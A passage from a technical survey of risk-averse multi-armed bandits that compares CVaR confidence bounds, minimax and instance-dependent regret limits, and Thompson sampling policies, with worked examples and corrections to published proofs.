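| CVaR, minimax | $1/(\tau\Delta^2)$ | 2,000 |
| CVaR, Lipschitz | $1/(\tau^2\Delta^2)$ | 40,000 |

Among 2,000 losses, about 100 fall in the tail, which is as many observations as are needed in total to estimate the mean. The Lipschitz bound requires 20 times as many losses, or 40,000.

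### Two arms that are hard to tell apart

Suppose an arm loses 1 with probability $p\le\tau$ and otherwise loses nothing. All its losses fall in the tail, so its CVaR is $p/\tau$. Two such arms whose loss probabilities differ by $\varepsilon$ have CVaRs that differ by $\varepsilon/\tau$.

The two arms' distributions differ much less than their CVaRs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, for telling one distribution from another. The number of observations needed to tell two arms apart is roughly one divided by this divergence. For loss probabilities $\tau$ and $\tau-\varepsilon$, the divergence is at most $2\varepsilon^2/\tau$ unless $\varepsilon$ is close to $\tau$. A CVaR gap of $\Delta$ means $\varepsilon=\tau\Delta$, so the divergence is of order $\tau\Delta^2$ and the policy needs about $1/(\tau\Delta^2)$ observations.

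Wang and colleagues obtain a regret bound by adapting an argument that Lattimore and Szepesvári use for the mean. In the original problem, arm 1 loses with probability $\tau-\varepsilon$ and every other arm loses with probability $\tau$, so arm 1 is best by a gap of $\varepsilon/\tau$. The policy has only $n$ pulls, so at least one of the other $K-1$ arms receives at most $n/(K-1)$ of them on average. The altered problem changes only that arm, which now loses with probability $\tau-2\varepsilon$. This makes it the best arm, better than arm 1 by $\varepsilon/\tau$.

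A policy with low regret would have to pull arm 1 more than half the time in the original problem and less than half the time in the altered one. But only pulls of the changed arm provide evidence about which problem it faces, and there are few of these. The total divergence between the two problems is at most $8n\varepsilon^2/((K-1)\tau)$. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality converts this into a minimum probability of error, and the two regrets add up to at least

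$$\frac{n\varepsilon}{4\tau}\exp\Big(-\frac{8n\varepsilon^2}{(K-1)\tau}\Big).$$

Choosing $\varepsilon=\sqrt{(K-1)\tau/(8n)}$ makes the exponent −1. The larger of the two regrets is at least half the sum, which gives the theorem.

A horizon of $(K-1)/\tau$ pulls is long enough for this argument. The printed theorem requires only $n\ge\sqrt{(K-1)/(8\tau)}$, which is too weak. With a million arms and $\tau=0.05$, this condition allows a horizon of 1,582 pulls. The bound is then about 2,700, but regret cannot exceed 1,582 because each pull adds at most 1.

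Wang and colleagues conclude that more risk aversion makes the problem harder in an information-theoretic sense. On these arms, though, CVaR is the mean divided by $\tau$, so every policy's CVaR regret is $1/\tau$ times its regret for the mean. Telling a loss probability of 0.05 from one of 0.045 takes the same number of pulls whether or not the learner is risk-averse, but risk aversion raises the regret for each pull of the worse arm from 0.005 to 0.1.

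### The Bernstein margin

The Lipschitz margin is too wide because it ignores how rarely the tail matters. Let $q$ be an arm's value-at-risk. The CVaR formula is then $q+\mathbb{E}(X-q)_+/\tau$, and the tail excess $(X-q)_+$ is zero except with probability at most $\tau$. Since it never exceeds 1, its variance is at most $\tau$. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of 1/4, as if half the losses were 0 and half were 1. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance. With $\ell=\ln(Kn/\delta)$, it bounds the error in the average excess over $m$ pulls by $\sqrt{2\tau\ell/m}+\ell/m$. Dividing by $\tau$ gives the margin for CVaR,

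$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{\tau m}}+\frac{\ell}{\tau m}.$$

Bernstein-UCB subtracts this margin from the estimated CVaR and pulls the arm with the lowest result. This is the lower-confidence-bound rule with a different margin, although the paper states it for rewards and searches for the threshold numerically. The search is unnecessary because the margin does not depend on the threshold and sorting the losses gives the estimated CVaR directly.

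For large $m$, the Bernstein margin is $2\sqrt\tau$ times as wide as a Hoeffding or DKW margin with the same $\ell$, so it is narrower only if $\tau$ is below 1/4. At $\tau=0.05$, with two arms, a million pulls and $\delta=0.05$, the Bernstein margin after 40,000 pulls of an arm is about 0.14, compared with 0.30 for the other two. With the Bernstein margin, the policy therefore needs roughly a fifth as many pulls to reject a bad arm. The factor of 20 in the earlier table ignores the constants.

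This margin makes the policy optimistic without requiring it to locate the quantile. The estimated CVaR is a minimum over thresholds, so it is at most the value at the best arm's true $q$, and Bernstein's inequality controls the error at that one fixed point. The proof also has to show that the estimate for the pulled arm is not much too low. For this, Wang and colleagues prove a separate inequality that covers continuous, discrete and mixed losses. With probability at least $1-\delta$, they obtain

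$$\sum_{t=1}^n(\rho_{I_t}-\rho_*)\le4\ell\sqrt{\frac{Kn}{\tau}}+\frac{16K\ell^2}{\tau}.$$

Their proof of the separate inequality mistakenly bounds the standard deviation of the indicator of an event with probability $\eta$ by $\eta$, when it can be close to $\sqrt\eta$. Correcting this may change the constants 4 and 16, but not the rate.

The printed constants in the Bernstein-UCB bound are already large. For two arms, $\tau=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound drops below $n$, the largest possible regret, only after about 470,000 pulls, compared with about 73,000 for the gap-free bound for the DKW margin. Bernstein-UCB has the better rate and the narrower margin, but its published guarantee is weaker at moderate $\tau$.

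### Brown-UCB and continuous losses

Alex Tamkin and colleagues proposed a similar policy, Brown-UCB, in 2019. It is named after an inequality that David Brown published in 2007, and its margin, $\sqrt{5\ln(3/\delta)/(\tau m)}$, also grows like $1/\sqrt\tau$. Wang and colleagues point out that Brown's inequality requires continuous losses. For such losses, CVaR is the average loss beyond the quantile, so it is roughly enough to apply Hoeffding's inequality to the worst $\tau m$ observations. This argument fails for discrete losses such as those of arm A. The arms in the lower bound also lose only 0 or 1, so the guarantee for Brown-UCB does not cover them, as it would have to in order to be minimax-optimal.

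*Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* raises a different objection, that Tamkin and colleagues apply Brown's inequality for losses to rewards, which reverses the direction of the error. The paper repairs the derivation with the inequality for the correct direction, but this brings back a margin proportional to $1/\tau$.

The original margin is still wide enough. If it is at least 1, the index is at most 0 and cannot exceed the true CVaR. If it is below 1, Bernstein's inequality with variance $\tau$ shows that the index exceeds the true CVaR with probability at most $(\delta/3)^{15/8}$, which is less than $\delta$. This holds for every distribution on $[0,1]$, so the policy does not need the continuity that the published proof assumes.

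The same question arose for sequential problems, where the learner makes several decisions in each episode and the objective is the CVaR of the episode's total loss. Wang and colleagues achieved the $1/\sqrt\tau$ rate only when the total loss has a density bounded away from zero, and left open whether this condition was necessary. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removed the condition without changing the algorithm.

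The algorithm picks the threshold $b$ that minimises $b$ plus $1/\tau$ times the estimated average excess of the loss over $b$. This expression equals 1 at $b=1$, where there is no excess, so its minimum is at most 1 and the estimated average excess at the chosen threshold is at most $\tau$. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 never exceeds its mean, so the variance of the excess is at most $\tau$ plus the estimation error, even if the chosen threshold is far from the true quantile. Chen notes that the remaining terms in the bound still grow like $1/\tau$ and may dominate if $\tau$ shrinks as the horizon grows. Bernstein-UCB has such a term too, and in the example with two arms and $\tau=0.05$, it is the larger part of the bound for about the first 157,000 pulls.

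### How published bounds depend on τ

In *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits*, Chang, Zhu and Tan (2020) compare bounds on pull counts for four confidence-bound policies: CVaR-LCB, from an early version of Prashanth and Bhat's work; two different policies both called CVaR-UCB, one by Khajonchotpanya and colleagues and one by Tamkin and colleagues; and RC-LCB, which adds a limit on risk. All four bounds grow like $1/(\tau^2\Delta^2)$, as does Tan and colleagues' bound for Risk-LCB.

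| Policy | Quantity bounded | Dependence on $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-LCB, CVaR-LCB | pulls of a bad arm | $1/\tau^2$ |
| CVaR-UCB (both versions) | pulls of a bad arm | $1/\tau^2$ |
| RC-LCB, if no arm meets the limit | pulls of a bad arm | $1/\tau^2$ |
| Brown-UCB, continuous losses | worst-case regret | $1/\sqrt\tau$ |
| Bernstein-UCB | worst-case regret | $1/\sqrt\tau$ |
| CVaR-UCBVI, sequential problems | worst-case regret, leading term | $1/\sqrt\tau$ |
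| Every policy (lower bound) | worst-case regret | at least $1/\sqrt\tau$ |

A pull count of order $1/\tau^2$ corresponds to worst-case regret of order $1/\tau$, so the regret bounds for the policies in the first three rows exceed the lower bound by a factor of $1/\sqrt\tau$, about 4.5 at $\tau=0.05$. A finer analysis of the CVaR-UCB policy by Tamkin and colleagues improves its bound.

Chang and colleagues report a smaller bound for their own policy, CVaR-TS, but the bound relies on an incorrect CVaR formula for normally distributed losses. The formula multiplies the mean by $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, when the factor should be 1. At $\alpha=0.95$, this means that adding 1 to every loss would raise the CVaR by 19 instead of 1. The error also explains their surprising conclusion that the problem becomes risk-neutral as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

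### Worst cases and single problems

The minimax bound applies to the worst-case arms for a given $\tau$ and $n$. On a fixed problem, lowering $\tau$ also changes the gaps between arms, and a wider gap can compensate for having less relevant data.

In a given problem, the number of times a policy must pull an inferior arm depends on how much that arm's distribution would have to change to make it the best. Any policy that does well on all problems must pull the arm at least about $\ln n / D$ times, where $D$ is the smallest divergence between the arm's distribution and one that would make it best. Suppose arm A loses 1 with probability 0.1 and arm B always loses 0.2. The gap between them widens as $\tau$ falls from 0.2 to 0.05. At $\tau=0.2$, A would beat B if its probability of losing 1 were below 0.04. At $\tau=0.05$, the probability would have to be below 0.01, which is easier to rule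 out. $D$ therefore rises from 0.034 to 0.144, and the minimum number of pulls of A falls from about $30\ln n$ to about $7\ln n$. Over the same range, the leading term of the DKW bound on these pulls rises from about $2{,}200\ln n$ to $5{,}000\ln n$.

An experiment in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* shows both effects. The arms are four planting dates for maize in a crop simulator, and each of the 10,000 pulls simulates one season and returns its yield. CVaR is the average yield over the worst fraction $\tau$ of seasons. The table compares a policy with the Lipschitz margin (U-UCB) and one based on Thompson sampling (B-CVTS). The column for equal pulls is calculated from the CVaRs in the paper. Regret is in tonnes per hectare, summed over all seasons.

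| $\tau$ | Equal pulls of all dates | Lipschitz margin | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,203 | 3,128 | 192 |
| 0.2 | 6,028 | 4,867 | 202 |
| 0.8 | 3,695 | 1,411 | 287 |

The Lipschitz policy learned almost nothing at $\tau=0.05$, where its regret is 98 per cent of what equal pulls would give. Its regret is lower there than at $\tau=0.2$ only because the dates differ less in their worst 5 per cent of seasons, when all the harvests are poor. The share is 81 per cent at $\tau=0.2$ and 38 per cent at 0.8. For Thompson sampling, it stays between 3 and 8 per cent and does not rise steadily as $\tau$ falls. On this problem, most of the apparent harm from risk aversion came from the margin.

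### Harm during exploration

A low-regret policy can still cause considerable harm while it learns. An optimistic policy tries every arm at least once and keeps returning to a dangerous arm until the data rule out that it is safe.

In the medical example, suppose a 10,000-patient trial minimises CVaR at $\tau=0.05$, with a DKW margin that fails with probability at most $n^{-2}$ at each sample size. The policy would give about 1,500 patients treatment B, which has the rare bad reaction, and about 75 of them would be ill for 30 days. The logarithmic term in the regret theorem includes these patients, but the theorem offers them no protection from the reaction.

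Any policy with low regret on all problems must do some testing of bad arms, because of the lower bound on pulls. A decision maker can refuse to test, as pessimistic policies largely do, but may then never find the best arm.

Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020), in *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits*, take a different approach and treat risk as a constraint. The user sets a limit $c$ on CVaR, and the best arm is the one with the lowest mean loss among those that meet the limit. This avoids having to trade a day of average illness against a day of tail risk. Their policy, RC-LCB (Risk-Constrained Lower Confidence Bound), works as follows in each round:

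- It keeps every arm whose lower confidence bound on CVaR is at most $c$.
- Among these arms, it pulls the one with the lowest confidence bound on the mean.
- If no arm remains, it pulls the one with the lowest confidence bound on CVaR.

At the end, the policy also reports whether it believes that any arm meets the limit.

For sub-Gaussian losses and a known horizon, Kagrecha and colleagues prove that the policy pulls every non-optimal arm at most a logarithmic number of times. If an arm meets the limit but its mean is too high by $g$, the bound is $16\sigma^2\ln n/g^2+5$. The most troublesome arms are those they call deceivers, which have a mean at least as low as the best permitted arm but exceed the risk limit. If a deceiver's CVaR exceeds the limit by $h$, the policy pulls it at most

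$$\frac{4\ln(2Dn^2)}{d\,\tau^2h^2}+2$$

times on average, where $D$ and $d$ depend only on $\sigma$ and the paper gives no values for them. If some arm meets the limit, the policy wrongly reports that none does with probability at most $1/n$. If none does, it makes the opposite mistake with probability at most $K/n$ once the horizon is long enough. Kagrecha and colleagues also show that no policy with low regret on all problems can make both errors exponentially unlikely as the horizon grows.

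The constraint applies to the arms that RC-LCB eventually settles on, not to each pull. The paper's description mentions upper confidence bounds on CVaR, but the algorithm uses lower ones, so it drops an arm only when the data show that it is too risky. If the limit in the medical example is 10 days, treatment B is a deceiver, because its mean is lower than A's but its CVaR is 30 days. With the DKW margin in place of the unspecified constants, the policy would need about 8,000 pulls of B to exclude it. Until then, it compares the treatments by their means, which makes B look better. In a trial with 10,000 patients, about 7,000 would receive B, far more than under the policy that minimises CVaR directly.

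The trial could protect these patients by admitting only treatments whose upper confidence bound is below the limit. But no treatment meets that condition before the first pull, so the trial would have to start with a treatment that earlier evidence had shown to be safe.

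## Tighter confidence bounds and the best achievable regret

The Lipschitz margin, which prevented almost all learning on the maize problem at $\tau=0.05$, is $L$ times the radius of the confidence band around the empirical distribution. Because $L$ is a worst case over every pair of distributions on the range of losses, the margin can be much larger than the error possible near an arm's data. Losses lie in $[0,1]$ below unless stated otherwise.

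### The lowest risk in the confidence band

By the DKW inequality, the true distribution $F$ is probably within some radius $c$ of the empirical distribution $\hat F$ at every threshold. Liang and Luo use the smallest risk of any distribution in this band as the lower confidence bound:

$$\min\big\{\rho(G):\ \|G-\hat F\|_\infty\le c\big\}.$$

Let $a$ be the smallest possible loss. For a monotone risk measure, the minimiser is the distribution function $\min\{\hat F(x)+c,\,1\}$ for $x\ge a$, because it is at least as high as every other one in the band and so makes small losses as likely as the band allows. It moves the largest losses in $\hat F$, with total probability $c$, to $a$.

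For CVaR, this means discarding the worst share $c$ of the losses and averaging the next share $\tau$. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) gives the result in closed form. If $\hat C_s$ is the average of the worst share $s$ of the observed losses and $\tau+c<1$, the bound is

$$\Big(1+\frac c\tau\Big)\hat C_{\tau+c}-\frac c\tau\,\hat C_c .$$

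Suppose an arm has given 100 losses of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and $\tau=0.2$. The estimated CVaR is 0.905. At 95 per cent confidence, $c$ is 0.136, so the bound discards the 13 largest losses and a little over half of the 14th, then averages the next 20, which gives 0.77. Subtracting the Lipschitz margin of $5\times0.136$ would give only 0.23.

The bound can be raised slightly further. For an optimistic policy, the only estimation error that matters is underestimating how often losses are small, so the one-sided DKW inequality is enough. This replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(1/\delta)$, which reduces $c$ to 0.122 and raises the bound to 0.78.

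The closed form does not contain the largest or smallest possible loss, so unlike the Lipschitz margin, it requires no known cap on losses. It requires only enough pulls to make $c$ smaller than $1-\tau$. In the example, three pulls are enough at 95 per cent confidence.

Tamkin and colleagues introduced this shift for CVaR in their policy CVaR-UCB. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Dann and colleagues, 2019) used it in reinforcement learning. Both papers work with rewards, so they move the lowest rewards to the highest possible value. Outside bandits, *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the same band to bound quantiles and CVaR from simulations of a system.

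Liang and Luo extend the shift to all monotone risk measures. Without monotonicity, the shift can fail to give a lower bound. For example, if risk is the mean loss plus half the standard deviation, an arm that always loses 1 has risk 1. Moving a tenth of its losses to 0 raises the risk to 1.05, so the supposed lower bound would exceed the arm's true risk.

### Local Lipschitz constants

Liang and Luo also propose a simpler improvement, which keeps the usual margin but takes the Lipschitz constant only over distributions in the band. If $b$ is the largest possible loss, this local constant for CVaR is

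$$L_{\text{loc}}=\frac{b-\hat F^{-1}(1-\tau-c)}{\tau},$$

compared with $(b-a)/\tau$ for the global one. (Liang and Luo define CVaR with $\alpha$ as the confidence level, but their constants and regret bound use $\alpha$ for the tail fraction. All their formulas appear here with $\tau$.) In the example, the local constant is 1.65 and the global one is 5. The three lower bounds always have the same order:

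$$\rho(\hat F)-Lc\ \le\ \rho(\hat F)-L_{\text{loc}}\,c\ \le\ \min_{\|G-\hat F\|_\infty\le c}\rho(G).$$

Here they are 0.23, 0.68 and 0.77.

The gain depends on the arm. For CVaR, the shift lowers the estimate by $c/\tau$ times the difference between the average discarded loss and the average loss that replaces it in the tail. This difference is small when losses are evenly spread, but it can reach 1 when every loss is 0 or 1. The global constant is exact when the difference is 1. In the earlier example of an arm with 40 losses of 1 in 400 pulls, both methods give a lower bound of 0.16. Wang and colleagues proved their minimax lower bound with arms of this kind, so the shift cannot improve the worst-case dependence on $\tau$.

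Under the Wasserstein distance, CVaR has the same local and global constant, $1/\tau$. Liang and Luo state that minimising over the Wasserstein ball then gives exactly the usual bound, but this does not always hold for lower bounds. Suppose all observed losses are 0.5, the radius is 0.1 and $\tau=0.2$. The usual lower bound is $0.5-0.1/0.2=0$. But every distribution in the ball has a mean of at least 0.4, and CVaR is never below the mean, so the lowest possible CVaR is 0.4.

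### The regret of CVaR-UCB

For a known horizon, Liang and Luo prove that choosing the arm with the lowest shifted CVaR gives

$$R_n\le\frac{4\ln(\sqrt2\,n)}{\tau^2}\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{(b-q_i)^2}{\Delta_i}+3\sum_i\Delta_i ,\qquad q_i=F_i^{-1}(1-\tau-2c_i),$$

where $c_i$ solves $2c_i(b-q_i)/\tau=\Delta_i$. The bound that Tamkin and colleagues proved for the same policy has $(b-a)^2$ in place of $(b-q_i)^2$. The improvement is therefore large when an arm's tail covers only a small part of the range. The proof uses the radius $\sqrt{\ln(2n^2)/(2m)}$ after $m$ pulls, whereas the printed algorithm uses $\sqrt{\ln(2Kn^2)/m}$. This is more than $\sqrt2$ times as wide, so the printed constants do not apply to the printed algorithm.

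Suppose one arm always loses 0.75 and the other's losses are uniform on $[0,1]$. At $\tau=0.2$, the uniform arm has a CVaR of 0.9, so it is worse by 0.15. Solving for $c_i$ gives $b-q_i=0.3$, which makes the leading term 11 times smaller than with the global constant. Over a million pulls, the bound on regret falls from about 9,400 to 850. As the gap shrinks, $b-q_i$ approaches $\tau$, so the two factors of $\tau^2$ cancel and the leading term becomes $4\ln(\sqrt2\,n)/\Delta_i$, the same as for a mean.

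A shorter argument gives a better bound and does not use Lipschitz constants at all. Let $d_i$ be the supremum distance from $F_i$ to the nearest distribution whose risk is at most $\rho_*$, the risk of the best arm. Suppose the bands of arm $i$ and the best arm both contain the true distributions. If the policy pulls arm $i$, that arm's index is at most $\rho_*$, so some distribution in its band has risk at most $\rho_*$. This distribution is within $c$ of $\hat F_i$, which is itself within $c$ of $F_i$. Hence $2c\ge d_i$, and solving for the number of pulls gives

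$$\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)]\le\frac{4\ln(\sqrt2\,n)}{d_i^2}+3 .$$

For the uniform arm, shifting a share $d$ of the losses lowers CVaR by exactly $d$, so $d_i=0.15$ and the regret bound falls from 850 to about 380.

This argument depends only on $d_i$, so it also covers risk measures that are not Lipschitz. Under the distortion measure with $w(p)=\sqrt p$, which has no Lipschitz constant, an arm that loses 1 with probability 0.1 has a risk of 0.32. To match an arm that always loses 0.2, its loss probability would have to fall to 0.04. So $d_i=0.06$, and the policy has logarithmic regret on this problem.

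Experiments support the theoretical gain, but the size of the improvement varies. According to Liang and Luo, Tamkin and colleagues found that CVaR-UCB improved on U-UCB, the policy with the global constant, by an order of magnitude. Liang and Luo repeated the comparison on the same problems, an easy one with $\tau=0.25$ and a hard one with $\tau=0.25$ and $0.05$. In each case, CVaR-UCB had lower regret than the policies with the global or local constant. On the maize problem, *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* reports that CVaR-UCB had a regret of 760 at $\tau=0.05$, about a quarter of U-UCB's, and 888 at $\tau=0.8$, about three fifths of U-UCB's.

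### The least exploration that any policy needs

The distance $d_i$ measures how far an arm's distribution would have to move to make the arm as good as the best one. The lower bound on pulls introduced earlier uses the same idea, but measures the move by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let $\mathcal G$ be the class of distributions that the arm might have, and define

$$D_i=\inf\big\{\mathrm{KL}(F_i,G):\ G\in\mathcal G,\ \rho(G)\le\rho_*\big\}.$$

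Consider any policy whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of $n$ on every problem in the class. For CVaR, *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* proves that such a policy must satisfy

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)]}{\ln n}\ge\frac1{D_i}$$

for every suboptimal arm $i$. Multiplying by $\Delta_i$ and summing over the arms gives a lower bound on regret.

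The proof compares the original problem with one in which arm $i$ has a distribution $G$ that makes it the best arm. After $m$ pulls of arm $i$, typical data are about $e^{mD_i}$ times less likely under $G$ than under $F_i$. Suppose the policy usually stopped pulling arm $i$ after only $(1-\varepsilon)\ln n/D_i$ pulls. This factor would then be $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, so in the altered problem the policy would stop equally early with probability of order $n^{-(1-\varepsilon)}$. Each such run has regret proportional to $n$, so the expected regret would be of order $n^\varepsilon$, which contradicts the assumption that the policy does well on every problem.

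For the uniform arm, a numerical calculation gives $D_i\approx0.143$ when $\mathcal G$ contains all distributions on $[0,1]$, so the minimum is about $7\ln n$ pulls. The upper bound from $d_i$ is about $178\ln n$. Some of this difference is unavoidable with the supremum distance, because Pinsker's inequality implies $D_i\ge2d_i^2$, which makes the upper bound from $d_i$ at least eight times the lower bound.

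Replacing the supremum band by a Kullback–Leibler ball is a natural way to close the gap. Agrawal, Juneja and Koolen, in *Regret-Minimization in Risk-Averse Bandits*, do this for a weighted sum of the mean loss and CVaR. In round $t$, their index for an arm with $m$ pulls is

$$\min\big\{\rho(G):\ G\in\mathcal G,\ m\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat F_i,G)\le\ln t+2\ln\ln t+2\ln(1+m)+1\big\},$$

and the policy pulls the arm with the lowest index.

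The change of distance helps most when losses are 0 or 1 and losses of 1 are rare, where the shift gains nothing. For the earlier arm with 40 losses of 1 in 400 pulls, the supremum band at 95 per cent confidence allows a loss probability as low as 0.032, while a Kullback–Leibler ball at the same confidence allows none below 0.064. At $\tau=0.2$, this raises the lower bound on CVaR from 0.16 to 0.32. A given change in a probability increases the divergence more when the probability is small, so the ball is narrower for rare losses, as the Bernstein margin is.

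Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that their policy reaches the lower bound but don't prove it. The missing step is to show that a bad arm's data rarely make it look much closer to the best arm than it is. The index is also harder to compute because CVaR is concave in the distribution. The distributions with CVaR below a given level therefore do not form a convex set, and computing the index requires an outer search over the threshold in the CVaR formula.

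### Thompson sampling that reaches the lower bound

Two policies in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* provably match the lower bound for CVaR, and the paper describes them as the first to do so. They use random perturbation instead of a confidence bound. For losses, B-CVTS works as follows:

- It adds one artificial loss, equal to the smallest possible value, to each arm's history.
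- In each round it draws random weights for the entries in each history, uniformly from all non-negative weights that add up to 1.
- It computes the CVaR of each weighted history and pulls the arm with the lowest.

The artificial loss lets the policy recover from a bad start. In the problem where MARAB can fail, arm 1 always loses 0.5, and MARAB never returns to arm 2 if that arm's first pull gives a loss of 1. Under B-CVTS, arm 2's history then contains the real loss of 1 and the artificial loss of 0. At $\tau=0.2$, its weighted CVaR is below 0.5 whenever the real loss has a weight below 0.1, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening in each round. Arm 1's value is almost always 0.5 after a few pulls, so the policy usually returns to arm 2 within a few dozen rounds.

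The random weights also produce the right amount of exploration in the long run. After $m$ pulls of a bad arm, the probability that its weighted CVaR falls below $\rho_*$ is roughly $e^{-mD_i}$. Once $m$ exceeds $\ln n/D_i$, this probability is below $1/n$ per round, and further mistakes of this kind add little. The paper proves that

$$R_n\le\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\Delta_i\ln n}{D_i}+o(\ln n)$$

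for continuous losses with a known limit on the favourable side. A second policy, M-CVTS, achieves the same for losses with finitely many known values. It draws the probabilities of these values from a Bayesian posterior distribution that starts from a uniform prior.

The theorem doesn't specify the size of the $o(\ln n)$ term, so unlike the bounds for confidence-bound policies, it gives no numerical bound on regret at a particular horizon. The table therefore shows average regret from the paper's experiments on randomly generated problems. The Thompson policy is M-CVTS for the discrete arms and B-CVTS for the others, whose rewards follow mixtures of ten truncated normal distributions.

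| Problem | Pulls | U-UCB | CVaR-UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 discrete arms, $\tau=0.5$ | 10,000 | 369 | 188 | 49 |
| 5 discrete arms, $\tau=0.9$ | 10,000 | 189 | 186 | 43 |
| 30 mixture arms, $\tau=0.05$ | 10,000 | 2,150 | 2,016 | 211 |
| 30 mixture arms, $\tau=0.05$ | 40,000 | 8,493 | 6,894 | 264 |

With 30 arms, CVaR-UCB barely improves on the global constant at first. Its regret more than triples when the horizon quadruples, while Thompson sampling's rises by a quarter. Tighter confidence bounds can thus still be far too wide at practical horizons. The artificial outcome requires a known limit, but a cautious overestimate of that limit had little effect on performance.

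Liang and Luo point out that CVaR-UCB has two practical advantages. It can update its CVaR values incrementally, whereas B-CVTS has to draw new weights for the whole history in every round. CVaR-UCB can also handle losses that are bounded on only one side.

### From CVaR to any continuous risk measure

The same method can use risk measures other than CVaR, since one can compute any risk measure of the weighted history. Joel Chang and Vincent Tan proposed this general policy, $\rho$-NPTS, in 2022. Each observation has its own random weight, so the number of weights grows with the data. Chang and Tan could not prove that the policy reaches the lower bound, because their probability bound contained a factor of order $m^{m/2}$ after $m$ pulls, which grows faster than the exponential term shrinks.

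Chang solved this problem in June 2026 by grouping the observations into $M$ intervals. The total weights of the intervals also follow a Dirichlet distribution, but with at most $M$ components, however many observations there are. The factor that caused the problem then grows only like $m^{(M-1)/2}$, so the exponential term dominates it. Grouping changes the risk only slightly if the risk measure is continuous and the intervals are narrow. The intervals appear only in the proof, so the user does not have to choose them.

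The theorem for bounded rewards gives regret of $\sum_i\Delta_i\ln n/D_i+o(\ln n)$. It requires a unique best arm, bounded densities, a risk measure that is continuous under the supremum distance, and a mild condition that excludes constant measures. Risk-LCB uses a Lipschitz constant to compute its margin, but this policy has no margin, so continuity is enough and the theorem covers the square-root distortion. However, the density condition excludes any arm that gives some exact loss with positive probability, such as arms A and B and both medical treatments.

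One step of the proof needs a stronger assumption. Chang infers from continuity under the supremum distance that the risk measure is also continuous under the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which, unlike the supremum distance, stays small when the losses shift slightly. The inequality between the two distances supports only the converse. For example, the probability of a distribution's most likely single value is continuous under the supremum distance, but it jumps from 0 to 1 as a uniform distribution shrinks to a point. On bounded losses, CVaR, mean-variance and entropic risk are continuous under both distances, so this problem does not affect them.

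A variant for sub-Gaussian rewards drops the artificial outcome and pulls each arm once at the start. It uses neither the density bound nor $\sigma$, and Chang states the same regret formula for it. In this setting, the formula gives no finite bound for some measures, including the mean. Chang's lower bound allows all alternative distributions with finite divergence from the arm's own. Adding a tiny chance of a huge gain can therefore make any arm's mean the best while adding almost no divergence, so $D_i=0$ for the mean. Agrawal and colleagues restrict their class of distributions for this reason. CVaR does not have this problem because a rare gain hardly changes the average of the worst outcomes.

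In Chang's experiment with Risk-LCB, described earlier, $\rho$-NPTS stays close to the asymptotic lower bound. Risk-LCB has much higher regret, mainly because its margin includes an additive constant of 512. Using $L=4/3$ instead of Chang's $L=4$ would have changed little. With a gap of 0.3 and $\sigma=1/2$, Risk-LCB would still split its 10,000 pulls almost evenly, into about 4,760 and 5,240. CVaR-UCB would have been a more informative comparison.

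Both versions of $\rho$-NPTS process an arm's full history in each round, so the total computation grows with the square of the horizon. Chang suggests keeping a random sample of fixed size from each history, but it is not known whether the policy would remain optimal.

### The Sharpe ratio

Chang's other experiments involve the Sharpe ratio, a measure used by investors that divides the mean reward by its standard deviation, with higher values being better. The ratio is not monotone, so increasing a reward can lower it. For example, a coin toss between rewards of 1 and 3 has a ratio of 2, but raising the 3 to 9 lowers the ratio to 1.25.

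The ratio has a finite Lipschitz constant on the class in the theorem, although Chang writes that it has none and that Risk-LCB therefore cannot run. The ratio is unbounded near a constant reward, but Chang shows that a density of at most $B$ forces the variance to be at least $1/(32B^2)$. For rewards in $[0,1]$ and $B=4$, the constant is at most about 5,800 under the supremum distance. A margin based on it would be useless in practice, so Thompson sampling still has a clear advantage.

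Shah, Khurshid and Ghatak (2025), in *Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization under Thompson Sampling*, cite two earlier confidence-bound policies for the Sharpe ratio, UCB-RSSR and UCB-SR, with logarithmic regret, although Chang also describes the Sharpe ratio as a case where no earlier algorithm applies. Chang's new contribution is the exact constant in front of the logarithm, without assuming a parametric family of rewards.

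Shah and colleagues study a different ratio under the same name,

$$\frac{\mu_i}{r+\kappa\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\kappa$ sets the penalty for variance and $r>0$ keeps the denominator away from zero. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation can reverse a ranking. An arm with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 has a higher Sharpe ratio than an arm with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 (1.5 against 1). With $\kappa=1$ and $r=0.1$, the other formula gives 0.73 and 0.91.

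The SRTS policy assumes normally distributed rewards. In each round it draws a mean and variance for every arm from a Bayesian posterior and pulls the arm with the highest resulting ratio. Regret is measured over the whole sequence of rewards, so it includes the variance added by switching between arms. The stated upper and lower bounds are of order $\ln n$.

The printed upper bound does not follow from the paper's argument, for two reasons. The first is that the regret formula gives a positive weight to every arm's expected pulls, including the best arm's. Since the best arm receives nearly all $n$ pulls, the formula by itself gives a bound that grows linearly. This part can be repaired, because the ratio is a smooth function of the sequence's mean and variance, and a Taylor expansion shows that a logarithmic number of bad pulls adds only order $\ln n$ to the regret.

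The proof by Shah and colleagues also gives a logarithmic bound on bad pulls only when the arms differ in both mean and variance, although a learner needs just one of these differences to rank them. The bound's main term is the larger of two quantities, one for telling the means apart and one for telling the variances apart. With the error allowance used in the proof, the corresponding quantity grows like $(\ln n)^{3/2}$ if two arms have equal means or equal variances.

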